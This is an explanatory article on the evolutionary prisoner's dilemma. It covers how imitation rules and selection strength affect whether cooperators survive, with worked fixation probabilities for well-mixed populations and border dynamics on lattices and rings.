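# Imitation and selection strength in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma: when copying neighbours keeps cooperators alive

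## What is the puzzle, and what do imitation and selection strength mean?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on what others do. One of its central problems is how cooperation survives. A cooperator gives up something so that somebody else gains more, while a defector accepts the gain and gives up nothing. Defectors do better than the cooperators they meet, and successful behaviour spreads, so cooperators would be expected to disappear, but in many models they persist. Whether they do depends on how players copy one another, who can copy whom, and selection strength, which is how closely the copying follows the payoffs.

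### Three versions of the game

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. In *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), a review of how time and space affect such games, two cooperators each get the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), and two defectors each get the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1). When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets the "sucker's" payoff (S = 0) and the defector gets the temptation to defect (T = 5). In the usual notation, any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both see this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

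The donation game is a simple special case of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b > c > 0, and a defector does nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0, and in a mixed pair the cooperator gets −1 and the defector 3. Defecting saves exactly c whether the opponent cooperates or defects, which makes the algebra much easier.

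Most simulations on lattices use a third version, the weak prisoner's dilemma, which goes back to a 1992 study by Martin Nowak and Robert May. Here R = 1, P = S = 0, and T is a number above 1, usually no more than 2. This leaves only one number to vary, but it also means that a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0, the same as a defector would. A lone cooperator among defectors therefore loses nothing by cooperating. Roca and colleagues point out that the game borders the snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the best answer to a defector. A cooperator with four defecting neighbours gets 0 in the weak game, compared with −4c in the donation game, so cooperators' survival in the weak game is poor evidence that they would survive in the donation game.

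### Why the players copy instead of reasoning

Classical game theory assumes that players work out their best choice and that each knows the others are doing the same. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) describes the endless loop this creates even with two people, in which A thinks about B, who is thinking about A, and so on. In the 1970s the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price removed the need for this reasoning by treating the payoff as reproductive success, so that a strategy spreads because its carriers leave more offspring. The same mathematics can describe cultural change, where players need only look around and copy whoever is doing better.

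A player who calculated the best reply to their neighbours would defect in every strict prisoner's dilemma, on every network, because defecting is the best reply to any mix of neighbours. A player who imitates looks at which neighbours have earned a lot. A cooperator may be among them if its own neighbours cooperated, so cooperation can be copied.

Copying cannot bring back a strategy that nobody plays any more, so nothing changes once everyone cooperates or everyone defects. If players update one at a time and always have some chance of copying any neighbour, whatever the payoffs, a finite population on a connected network eventually reaches one of these two states. This can take a very long time. Szabó and Fáth note in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that the waiting time rises very rapidly with population size. Under a rule without randomness, a mixture of cooperators and defectors can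 last forever.

### The copying rules

Let x be the payoff of the player reconsidering their strategy, and y the payoff of a neighbour they might copy. The literature has many rules for this decision, but six cover most of it.

- In the voter model a player copies a random neighbour and ignores payoffs. Each of k neighbours has a chance of 1/k.
- Under the Fermi rule a player looks at one random neighbour and copies with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(y − x))), where β is the selection strength. The function comes from statistical physics.
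- Under proportional imitation a player also looks at one random neighbour, but copies only if y is larger than x, and then with probability (y − x)/Φ. The constant Φ is large enough to keep this below 1; the widest possible payoff gap will do.
- Under the death-birth rule a player drops their strategy and takes over that of one neighbour. The chance for each neighbour is F(y) divided by the sum of F over all neighbours, where F, the fitness, is a positive number that rises with payoff.
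- The imitation rule with own payoff has the same form, except that the player's own fitness F(x) joins the sum in the denominator. With probability F(x) divided by that sum, the player keeps their strategy.
- Under the copy-the-best rule a player takes the strategy of the highest earner among themselves and their neighbours. There is no randomness in it.

The Fermi rule and proportional imitation are both pairwise comparisons, in which the player sees one neighbour's payoff. Under death-birth and the imitation rule with own payoff, the player must see every neighbour's payoff. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* describes seeing one neighbour's payoff and seeing all of them as the two ends of a scale. Papers use the rule names differently. Roca and colleagues, for instance, use "death-birth" for a rule in which the player's own payoff also competes, which is the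 imitation rule with own payoff in the list above.

In the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, each player adds up the payoffs from games with four neighbours. Suppose a defector has one cooperating neighbour, so it earns 2. That cooperator's other three neighbours also cooperate, so it earns 3. The defector's other three neighbours are defectors who earn 2, 0 and 0. The rules give very different probabilities that this defector will become a cooperator at the next update.

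| Copying rule | Payoffs that matter | Can a player copy a lower earner? | Chance of turning cooperator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter model | none | yes | 25% |
| Fermi rule, β = 1 | own, one neighbour's | yes | 18% |
| Proportional imitation, Φ = 8 | own, one neighbour's | no | 3% |
| Death-birth, fitness = payoff | all neighbours' | yes | 60% |
| Imitation with own payoff, fitness = payoff | own, all neighbours' | yes | 43% |
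| Copy-the-best | own, all neighbours' | no | 100% |

The fate of cooperation depends on the balance between defectors copying cooperators and cooperators copying defectors, so the last column alone doesn't show which rules favour cooperators most. Much of the difference in that column reflects only how often players switch. Proportional imitation converts this defector 3% of the time, but gives the cooperator who earns 3 no chance of copying the defector who earns 2. The Fermi rule converts the defector 18% of the time, but also has the cooperator copy the defector 7% of the time.

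### Schlag's case for proportional imitation

Most of these rules are used because they are convenient for modelling, but the economist Karl Schlag gave an argument for proportional imitation in a discussion paper, *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996). He considers individuals who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs. Each sees the latest action and payoff of one other individual and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag asks which rules never lower the expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the payoffs of the actions.

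Only some copying rules pass, and no other rules do. When two individuals see each other, one earning x and the other y, the chance that the first copies the second, minus the chance that the second copies the first, must be proportional to y − x. Of the rules that satisfy this, the ones that improve payoffs fastest have the largest constant of proportionality, 1 divided by the full range of possible payoffs. Of those, proportional imitation is the only one under which nobody ever copies a lower earner, and it also involves the least switching.

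Copying anyone who did better can lead a population to the worse action. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 10. A safe action always pays 2, and a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, so the gamble pays 4 on average. When a gambler and a safe player compare payoffs, the gambler has earned less 60% of the time and switches to the safe action, while the safe player switches to the gamble only 40% of the time. A large population therefore drifts to the safe action, which pays half as much on average. Proportional imitation also takes into account the size of the payoff difference. The gambler then switches with probability 0.6 × 2/10 = 0.12 and the safe player with probability 0.4 × 8/10 = 0.32, so the population drifts to the gamble.

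When everyone in a large population uses this rule and observes others at random, the shares of the actions approximately follow the replicator equation, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory. In this equation, a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average.

But the argument assumes that an action's payoff doesn't depend on who takes it. Schlag extends it to games by matching players at random, so that everyone faces the same mix of opponents. The guarantee fails on a network, because a neighbour's payoff came from the neighbour's own opponents. The defector in the table earns 2 and has just one cooperating neighbour. If this player copies the cooperator who earns 3, and nobody else changes, their payoff falls to 1. Copying success can therefore leave the copier with a lower payoff, and this is how cooperation can spread.

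### Selection strength and noise

In the Fermi rule, β sets how strongly a payoff gap affects the chance of copying. The entries below are the probabilities that a player copies a neighbour it has picked for comparison.

| β | Neighbour earns 1 less | Equal payoffs | Neighbour earns 1 more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 50% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% |
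| 10 | 0.005% | 50% | 99.995% |

At β = 0 payoffs have no effect, and the rule is a voter model running at half speed, because the player copies with probability 1/2. At β = 0.1 selection is weak, so copying depends mostly on chance and only slightly on payoffs. At β = 10 a player almost always copies a neighbour who earns more and almost never copies one who earns less.

Physicists usually write the same rule with the noise K = 1/β, which is measured in the same units as payoff. When the neighbour's payoff exceeds the player's by K, the player copies the neighbour with a probability of about 73%. When the lead is much smaller than K, the probability stays close to 50%. Noise can represent mistakes, poor information about what others earned, or anything else that the payoffs leave out.

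The Fermi rule uses only the product of β and the payoff gap, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 10 has the same effect as multiplying β by 10. Adding a positive constant to every payoff doesn't change copying probabilities under the Fermi rule, but it weakens selection under death-birth updating when fitness equals payoff. For example, a neighbour with payoff 3 is 50% fitter than one with payoff 2, but adding 10 to both payoffs reduces that advantage to about 8%.

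In death-birth updating and the imitation rule that includes a player's own payoff, selection strength is part of the fitness formula. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) sets fitness to 1 − w + w × payoff, with w between 0 and 1. Fitness has to stay positive, which can cap w well below 1. In a donation game with c = 1, a cooperator with four defecting neighbours earns −4, so its fitness is 1 − 5w, which is negative when w exceeds 0.2. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026), a review, avoids the cap by setting fitness to exp(β × payoff), which is close to 1 + β × payoff when β is small.

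Very strong selection also means different things under different rules. With exponential fitness and a very large β, the imitation rule with own payoff becomes copy-the-best. Under death-birth, the player copies the best neighbour, even one who earns less than the player does. Under the Fermi rule, the player picks a random neighbour and copies it if it did better.

Values of β can also be hard to compare because a player with several opponents can either add up the payoffs or average them, and papers do not always point this out. Suppose a neighbour earns 1 more per opponent and β = 1. The chance of copying that neighbour is 73% with averaged payoffs, 98% with payoffs summed over four opponents, and above 99.9% with payoffs summed over eight. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) averages payoffs, while *Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master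 Equation* (2026) sums them over four neighbours in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and sets β to 1/300. The widest possible payoff gap between two neighbours in that game is 12, between a defector surrounded by cooperators and a cooperator surrounded by defectors, and it raises the chance of copying only from 50% to 51%. If everybody has k opponents, a given β with summed payoffs is equivalent to kβ with averaged ones. If players have unequal numbers of opponents, no single factor converts one into the other.

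### What "lower payoff" and "success" can mean

The puzzle says that cooperators earn less, and this phrase runs together three different comparisons.

Because T > R and P > S, a cooperator always earns less than a defector would against the same opponents, whatever the copying rule or network. Averaged over the population, cooperators may earn more or less than defectors, depending on whom they meet. Players, however, compare particular individuals, and in those comparisons either the cooperator or the defector may have earned more.

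Copying depends only on the payoffs in that last comparison. Take a ring of 20 players, ten cooperators in a row followed by ten defectors. Each plays the donation game (b = 3, c = 1) with the player on either side and adds up the two payoffs. The cooperators earn 3.4 on average and the defectors 0.6. But under a pairwise rule, players can change strategy only where a cooperator sits next to a defector. There the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 1, so the defectors advance despite their lower average. In the weak game of the earlier table, the cooperator earned 3 and the defector 2, so cooperation could spread, although a defector in the cooperator's place, with the same three cooperating neighbours, would have earned 6.

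The update rule determines whose payoffs are compared. The Fermi rule compares the player with one neighbour. The death-birth rule compares the player's neighbours with each other and ignores the player's own payoff. In a well-mixed population, where everybody meets everybody, all players have almost the same opponents, so cooperators earn less than defectors whichever comparison is used.

Theorists who work with weak selection usually count cooperation as successful if selection *favours* it. To test this, they start with one cooperator among N − 1 defectors and let copying continue until only one strategy is left. If payoffs do not matter, cooperation takes over with probability 1/N, and selection favours cooperation if the probability is higher than that. This is a modest standard. In a population of 100, a takeover probability of 1.2% meets it, although 98.8% of runs end with everyone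 defecting. Ohtsuki and colleagues needed a million runs per setting to measure differences of this kind.

Most lattice simulations measure coexistence instead. Roca and colleagues start with 10,000 players, half cooperators and half defectors, let each update about 10,000 times, and record the average share of cooperators over the last 1,000 rounds. Where players always have some chance of copying any neighbour, such a mixture would in theory eventually give way to a single strategy, but the simulations stop before then. Under copy-the-best, a mixture can last forever. In the ring of 20 players, for example, each cooperator at the edge has a cooperating neighbour who earns 4, more than anyone else in view, and each defector at the edge sees nobody who earns more than their own 3, so no one ever changes. Wang and colleagues show that the outcome can depend on β. On a 100 × 100 lattice with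 death-birth copying and T = 1.7 in the weak game, the population drifts quickly to a single strategy at β = 0.01 but settles into a lasting mixture at β = 0.1.

Neither kind of success implies the other. Under copy-the-best in the weak game, a lone cooperator on a lattice earns 0 while every defector next to it earns T, so it switches to defection at its first update and its probability of taking over is zero. Under the same rule, but starting from an even mixture of cooperators and defectors, Roca and colleagues find that cooperators persist in large numbers over much of the range of T.

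## What happens when anyone can copy anyone?

In a well-mixed population, where everyone meets and can copy everyone else, cooperators cannot protect themselves by clustering together. What happens to them depends on the copying rule, the selection strength and chance.

### Very large populations

Let x be the share of cooperators, and let π_C and π_D be the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector. At each step a random player looks at another random player and applies the Fermi rule. Nothing changes unless one of the two cooperates and the other defects. Defectors look at cooperators exactly as often as cooperators look at defectors, in a share x(1 − x) of all steps, so the direction of change depends only on who is more likely to copy. The defector copies the cooperator with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(π_C − π_D))), and the cooperator copies the defector with probability 1/(1 + exp(β(π_C −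 π_D))). Subtracting the second from the first gives tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2), where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. For a population so large that chance averages out, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, therefore obtain

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2).

One unit of time is a round, in which each player reconsiders once on average.

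In a large population, π_C − π_D equals x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P). Both brackets are negative in a prisoner's dilemma, so cooperators decline from any starting share at every β above 0, and β affects only the speed. In the donation game the payoff difference is always −c. With c = 1, the share of cooperators falls from 50% to 1% in about 920 rounds at β = 0.01, 92 rounds at β = 0.1 and 10 rounds at β = 1. Raising β further cannot shorten the fall below 4.6 rounds, because tanh cannot go below −1 and players still take time to reconsider. When β is small, tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2) is close to β(π_C − π_D)/2, and the equation becomes the replicator equation at β/2 times its usual speed.

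Cooperators disappear more slowly in the weak prisoner's dilemma, because the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators shrinks toward zero as cooperators become rare. With T = 1.5 and β = 1, their share takes about 410 rounds to fall from 50% to 1%, compared with 10 in the donation game. A short simulation of the weak game could easily end before they disappear.

Traulsen and colleagues also apply the same equation to the snowdrift game, where T > R > S > P, and find that cooperators and defectors can coexist. The payoff difference changes sign when the share of cooperators is x = (S − P)/(T + S − R − P), which has no equivalent in the prisoner's dilemma, and the population moves towards that share from either side. With T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, it settles at half cooperators.

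### One cooperator among defectors

In a finite population chance matters, and a cooperator can get lucky. Suppose j of the N players cooperate. The probability that the next step raises this number to j + 1 is

up(j) = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/(1 + exp(−β(π_C − π_D))),

and the probability that it falls to j − 1, down(j), is the same expression with the sign in the exponent reversed. The first two factors are the chances of picking one player of each kind. They cancel when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves a very simple ratio:

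r(j) = down(j)/up(j) = exp(−β(π_C − π_D)).

This is what makes the Fermi rule so convenient. Let φ(j) be the probability that cooperators eventually take over when they start with j players. From j, the population moves up, moves down or stays put, so φ(j) must be the average of φ(j + 1), φ(j − 1) and φ(j), weighted by the chances of those three moves. Rearranging gives

φ(j + 1) − φ(j) = r(j) × (φ(j) − φ(j − 1)).

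Each additional cooperator therefore adds r times as much to the chance of takeover as the previous one did. The first adds φ(1), the second r(1)φ(1), the third r(1)r(2)φ(1), and so on. All N additions must sum to 1, because N cooperators have already taken over. Hence

φ(1) = 1/(1 + r(1) + r(1)r(2) + … + r(1)r(2)…r(N − 1)).

At β = 0 every r is 1 and the formula gives 1/N. In a prisoner's dilemma every r is above 1 when β is above 0, because a defector always has a higher total payoff than a cooperator. Both play the same other N − 2 players, and the defector gets at least as much as the cooperator against each of them, even in the weak game. When the two play each other, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The denominator is therefore larger than N, and the cooperator's chance is below 1/N. Under the Fermi rule in a well-mixed population, selection never favours cooperation,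 whatever the values of β and N.

Traulsen and colleagues work through a case with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2 and N = 20, in which each player adds up the payoffs from 19 games. This is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 added to every payoff, which the Fermi rule ignores. When j players cooperate, a cooperator earns 2j + 17 and a defector 2j + 38. The gap is −21 for every j: the defector saves 1 in each of 19 games and also faces one more cooperator than the cooperator does, which is worth 2. So r = exp(21β) throughout, the sum is a geometric series, and k cooperators take over with probability

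φ(k) = (exp(21βk) − 1)/(exp(420β) − 1).

| β | One cooperator takes over | One defector takes over | Ten cooperators take over from ten defectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.061 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.0036 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.88 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Simulations with 10,000 runs per setting matched the formula. At β = 0.01, a defector who looks at a cooperator copies it 45% of the time, and a cooperator who looks at a defector copies it 55% of the time. This bias is small, but cooperation has to spread from one player to the other 19 against it, which makes a lone cooperator's chance of taking over 14 times smaller than at β = 0.

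### Population size times selection strength

Whether a given β is weak therefore depends on the number of players. In the donation game with averaged payoffs, the payoff gap is close to −c when N is large, and the chance of one cooperator taking over is close to (exp(βc) − 1)/(exp(Nβc) − 1). Pure luck would give a chance of 1/N. When βc is small, the ratio of the cooperator's chance to 1/N depends only on the product Nβc. It is 95% when Nβc = 0.1, 58% when Nβc = 1, and 0.05% when Nβc = 10. With c = 1, the ratio is therefore about 58% both for β = 0.01 in a population of 100 and for β = 0.001 in a population of 1,000.

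This is because the effects of luck and selection grow at different rates. In one round, luck raises or lowers the share of cooperators, x, by about √(x(1 − x)/N), while weak selection lowers it by about βc × x(1 − x)/2. Over t rounds, the effect of luck grows only like √t because the random changes partly cancel, while the effect of selection grows like t. Luck alone takes a number of rounds proportional to N to eliminate one of the strategies. If Nβc is far below 1, this happens before selection has had much effect, but if Nβc is far above 1, selection has determined the outcome long before then. *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different* (Wu, Bauer and colleagues, 2015) accordingly calls selection weak when β is much smaller than 1/N and strong when it is much larger.

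Summed payoffs make this worse because the gap itself grows with the number of opponents. In the example with 20 players, the exponent that matters is 420β, which is 4.2 at β = 0.01, even though Nβ is only 0.2.

### How long drift keeps cooperators around

A lone cooperator's strategy can persist for a while even if it never takes over. In *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, Altrock and Traulsen (2008) calculate how long this lasts under the Fermi rule. At β = 0, the strategy takes an average of 2N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)) single update steps to either vanish or take over. For N = 100, this is about 1,040 steps, or 10 rounds. Successful takeovers are much slower, averaging 2N(N − 1) steps, or 198 rounds for N = 100. Most lone cooperators' strategies vanish within a few rounds, but a rare few last for hundreds.

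At β = 0, a large population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors takes about 1.39N rounds on average to lose one of the strategies, though the times vary widely. For 10,000 players this is nearly 14,000 rounds, more than the roughly 10,000 rounds that Roca and colleagues ran in their lattice simulations. A well-mixed population of that size would often still contain both strategies at the end of such a run even without selection, so the survival of both does not by itself show that anything is protecting cooperators. Selection shortens this time considerably. In the donation game with c = 1 and β = 0.1, an evenly mixed population of 10,000 is down to its last cooperator after about 180 rounds.

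Weak selection removes lone cooperators slightly sooner than pure luck would, about 1% sooner for N = 100 and β = 0.001 in the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and averaged payoffs. The rare successful takeover still takes as long as it would under pure luck, at least to first order in β. At any selection strength, a lone cooperator who takes over needs, on average, exactly as long as a lone defector who does, although the cooperator succeeds less often.

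When R + P is smaller than T + S, as with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, weak selection slows successful takeovers, even those by defectors, who have the advantage throughout. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) shows that this happens under every pairwise comparison rule whose copying probability rises smoothly as the payoff gap passes through zero. For N = 100 and β = 0.001, the delay under the Fermi rule is only about 0.3%. The formulas for these corrections hold only for β up to about 1/N.

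### Rare mutation

Copying alone cannot bring back a lost strategy, so theorists who want to know which strategy a population plays in the long run add mutation, meaning that players occasionally switch at random, by mistake or by experiment. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, prove that when mutation is rare enough, the population spends almost all its time with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. Each mutant either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so theorists only need to calculate the chances of takeover.

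Let ρ_C be the chance that one cooperator takes over a population of defectors and ρ_D the chance that one defector takes over a population of cooperators. If mutation is equally common in both directions, the share of time in full cooperation is ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D). The ratio ρ_D/ρ_C is the product of all the r(j). In the example with 20 players, there are 19 of these, each equal to exp(21β), so the ratio is exp(399β). The population therefore cooperates for a share 1/(1 + exp(399β)) of the time, which is 50% at β = 0, 40% at β = 0.001 and 1.8% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01 it takes about 280 cooperating mutants, on average, to convert a population of defectors, and five defecting mutants to convert it back.

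Selection works against cooperation, but its share still reaches 40% because there are long periods in which everyone cooperates. These periods begin when cooperation takes over by chance and last until defection does the same. The share also depends on the mutation rates. If defectors mutated into cooperators ten times as often as cooperators mutated into defectors, the share at β = 0.01 would rise from 1.8% to 16%, even if the copying rule stayed the same.

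*Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) gives the usual threshold for the rare-mutation approximation, a mutation rate below 1/(N ln N) per update, or about one in 60 for N = 20 and one in 460 for N = 100. The threshold has this form because the number of steps a mutant strategy takes to die out or take over is roughly proportional to N ln N. If the population grows while the mutation rate stays fixed, mutation eventually becomes too frequent for the approximation. Cooperators are then almost always present, but only because mutation keeps producing them.

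Many current models combine a well-mixed population, the Fermi rule and mutation, often with selection that is far from weak. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* uses β = 1. At that β, with N = 100, b = 2, c = 1 and averaged payoffs, the plain donation game would spend about 10⁻⁴⁴ of the time in full cooperation. Lasting cooperation in such a model has to come from something the plain game lacks, such as the strategies with memory that Stewart and Plotkin (2014) study with the same copying process in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*.

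### Does the copying rule matter here?

Under weak selection it hardly does. Take any pairwise comparison rule in which the chance of copying is a rising function g of β times the payoff difference, and in which players sometimes copy someone who earned the same, so that g(0) is above 0. Wu, Altrock and colleagues show that the first-order effect of selection on a lone cooperator's chances depends on g only through 2g′(0)/g(0), the steepness of the rule at a payoff gap of zero relative to how often players copy an equal. When the defector's lead is a constant G, as in the donation game,

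φ(1) ≈ 1/N − ((N − 1)/(2N)) × βG × 2g′(0)/g(0).

For the Fermi rule the last factor is 1. A rule for which it is 2 behaves like the Fermi rule with β doubled. After this rescaling, any two such rules also agree to second order in β and differ only from the third order on. Intuitively, when payoff effects are tiny, players use only the small part of the curve around zero, and every smooth curve is nearly straight there. The exception is a curve that is flat at zero, for which the first- and second-order effects vanish.

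A straight-line copying rule closely matches the Fermi rule only when selection is weak. Suppose a player copies another with probability 1/2 + β × (other's payoff − own payoff)/4, which has the same slope as the Fermi rule when the payoffs are equal. In the example with 20 players and a payoff gap of 21, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over at β = 0.01 is 0.352% under the straight-line rule and 0.356% under the Fermi rule. At β = 0.05, the chance is almost nine times smaller under the straight-line rule. Once β passes about 0.095, the formula gives a negative probability of copying a cooperator, so that probability has to be set to zero and a lone cooperator can no longer take over.

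Some copying rules have no weak-selection version. If players copy only those who earned more, as under proportional imitation, a cooperator in a well-mixed population never earns more than a defector, so no defector copies it and its chance of taking over is exactly zero. For this reason, *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (2012) treats proportional imitation as equivalent to always copying a better earner. Both rules move the population in the same direction, but at different speeds. The small chance that cooperators have under the Fermi rule therefore comes entirely from players copying someone who earned less than they did.

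Pairwise comparison also differs from fitness-based rules under strong selection. In the Moran process, a standard model from population genetics, an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. In a well-mixed population this is almost the same as the death-birth rule. If fitness equals payoff in the example with 20 players, a lone cooperator takes over about once in 30,000 tries. Selection cannot get any stronger when fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, because w cannot exceed 1. Under the Fermi rule, however, the chance shrinks towards zero as β grows.

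Wu, Bauer and colleagues looked for fitness formulas and pairwise rules that match exactly for every game and every β. If the chance that one player copies another and the chance of the reverse must add up to 1, the only matching pair is fitness equal to exp(β × payoff) and the Fermi rule. They also give an example of a large mismatch, with ten players and a game in which each strategy earns more against the other than the other earns against itself. As β grows, the rare strategy's chance of taking over at first rises under both rules, then falls to zero under the Fermi rule but keeps rising towards a limit when fitness is 1 + β × payoff.

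In the prisoner's dilemma, such differences change only how badly cooperators do. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, cover a broad class of rules, including the Fermi rule and the Moran process, under which the strategy with the higher payoff is more likely to gain a player than to lose one. Under all these rules, the chance that a dominated strategy takes over shrinks exponentially as the population grows. Cooperation is dominated because it gets a lower payoff than defection against every opponent. Under the Fermi rule with averaged payoffs, each additional player multiplies a lone cooperator's chance of taking over by about exp(−βc), so at β = 0.1 and c = 1, ten more players cut it by a factor of about 2.7.

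Changing β cannot reverse the order either. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, point out that in two-player games with two strategies and rare mutation, the strategy that is more common at one selection strength is more common at all of them, under any pairwise rule. This does not always hold with more strategies. In a group game with cooperators, defectors and players who pay to punish defectors, the punishers were the most common under weak selection and the defectors at moderate strength. In games with three strategies and random payoffs, the ranking changed with selection strength at least once in about a quarter of cases. A weak-selection result for a game with more strategies therefore needs checking at the selection strength of interest.

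In the donation game with b = 2, c = 1, averaged payoffs and rare mutation that is equally common in both directions, a population spends at least a tenth of its time in full cooperation only if the selection strength β is below about 0.2 for 10 players, 0.022 for 100 and 0.0022 for 1,000. At β = 0.0022, a player who compares itself with someone earning 1 more copies them 50.05% of the time. In a well-mixed population, copying keeps cooperators going only by chance, and only when the population is small or earnings barely affect whom players copy.

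## How can a cooperator be copied when defection pays more?

In a well-mixed population every defector earns more than every cooperator, so a player who copies only higher earners never copies a cooperator. On a lattice, players have different neighbours, and a cooperator with cooperating neighbours can earn more than a defector one square away. The effect is clearest under copy-the-best, where selection is as strong as possible and players copy without any randomness.

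### A border between cooperators and defectors

Suppose each player on a square lattice plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and adds up the payoffs, and then all players update at once. For each cooperating neighbour, a cooperator earns 1 and a defector earns T, where T is between 1 and 2.

A lone defector among cooperators earns 4T. Its four neighbours earn 3 each, and no cooperator earns more than 4, so all four copy it in the next round. The five defectors now form a plus sign. The middle one has no cooperators left to exploit and earns 0, while the other four earn 3T each. Every cooperator next to them also has a cooperating neighbour who earns 4. If T is below 4/3, 3T is less than 4, so these cooperators keep cooperating and the plus sign never changes. If T is above 4/3, they copy the defectors and the group keeps growing.

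Now suppose that cooperators fill the left half of the lattice and defectors the right half, with a straight border between them. A cooperator at the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. A defector at the border has one and earns T, which is less than 3, so the defector copies the cooperator and the cooperator keeps its strategy. This happens in every row, so the border moves one column to the right each round.

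The border cooperator earns more only because more of its neighbours cooperate. If the defector switched alone, its payoff would fall from T to 1, but it gets 3 because the players above and below it switch in the same round.

With other payoffs, the border cooperator earns 3R + S and the border defector T + 3P. If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the cooperator earns 9 and the defector 8, so cooperators advance. In the donation game, the totals are 3b − 4c and b, so cooperators advance if b is more than 2c. Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, compare 5R + 3S with 3T + 5P for eight neighbours, which include those on the diagonals. In the weak game, cooperators then advance along a straight border if T is below 5/3.

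### Why this fails on a line

On a ring, where each player has two neighbours, a border cooperator and a border defector each have one cooperating neighbour and one defecting neighbour. The defector therefore earns more, T + P against the cooperator's R + S, or T against 1 in the weak game. On the square lattice, most of a border player's neighbours are on its own side, which helps cooperators and hurts defectors.

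Cooperators on a ring can still survive under copy-the-best. A border cooperator keeps cooperating if the cooperator behind it, who earns 2R, earns more than the neighbouring defector, who earns T + P. In the weak game, this requires T below 2. The border then never moves, as in the ring of 20 players described earlier.

Under proportional imitation, a border cooperator looks at one random neighbour, and if that neighbour is the defector, it may copy it. The better-paid cooperator on the other side doesn't help. Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011), in *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, prove what follows from this. They start with a random mixture of cooperators and defectors on a ring, and all players update at once. In every prisoner's dilemma, including the weak version, everyone ends up defecting with a probability that approaches 1 as the ring grows, and the time this takes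 grows at most in proportion to the number of players. They also show that defection wins on a complete graph, where everyone is everyone else's neighbour. (Copy-the-best gets there in a single round, because every player can see a defector who earned more than any cooperator.)

Starting with a bigger group of cooperators doesn't change the result of the prisoner's dilemma on a ring, but it does in some other games. In some versions of the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, Cooper and colleagues find that a lone cooperator always disappears but a group of four in a row takes over the ring. They conclude that studying a single invader can be misleading.

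Changing whom players observe can rescue cooperators on a ring. Nowak and Sigmund describe a 1995 model by Eshel, Sansone and Shaked in which each player observes n players on either side and adopts a strategy with a probability proportional to the scores of those who use it. Only players next to someone with the other strategy can switch. Cooperation wins if players observe enough others. The earlier ring of ten cooperators and ten defectors (b = 3, c = 1) shows why. Border cooperators earn 1, cooperators further in earn 4, border defectors earn 3 and all other defectors earn 0. If a player's own score counts too, the chances of switching are as follows.

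| Players observed on each side | Border defector turns cooperator | Border cooperator turns defector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 19% |

A player who sees only its immediate neighbours sees the cooperators who do worst, but one who looks further also sees cooperators who do well and defectors who earn nothing.

The outcome also depends on whether players copy people or actions. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with one-dimensional local interaction and imitation* (2009) places players around a circle and has them occasionally try the other strategy. If they copy successful players, only full defection lasts in the long run as these experiments become rare, but if they copy successful actions, full cooperation can emerge.

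In the donation game with two neighbours, suppose b is more than 2c and players copy the best-paid player in view. If one player in a row of cooperators defects by mistake, it earns 2b and both neighbours copy it, which makes three defectors. Single mistakes cannot remove this group, because if they reduce it to one defector, that defector earns 2b again and its neighbours copy it. A single mistake can, however, remove a group of three cooperators. If a member at its edge defects, the remaining two earn b − 2c each, next to defectors who earn b, and both of them defect.

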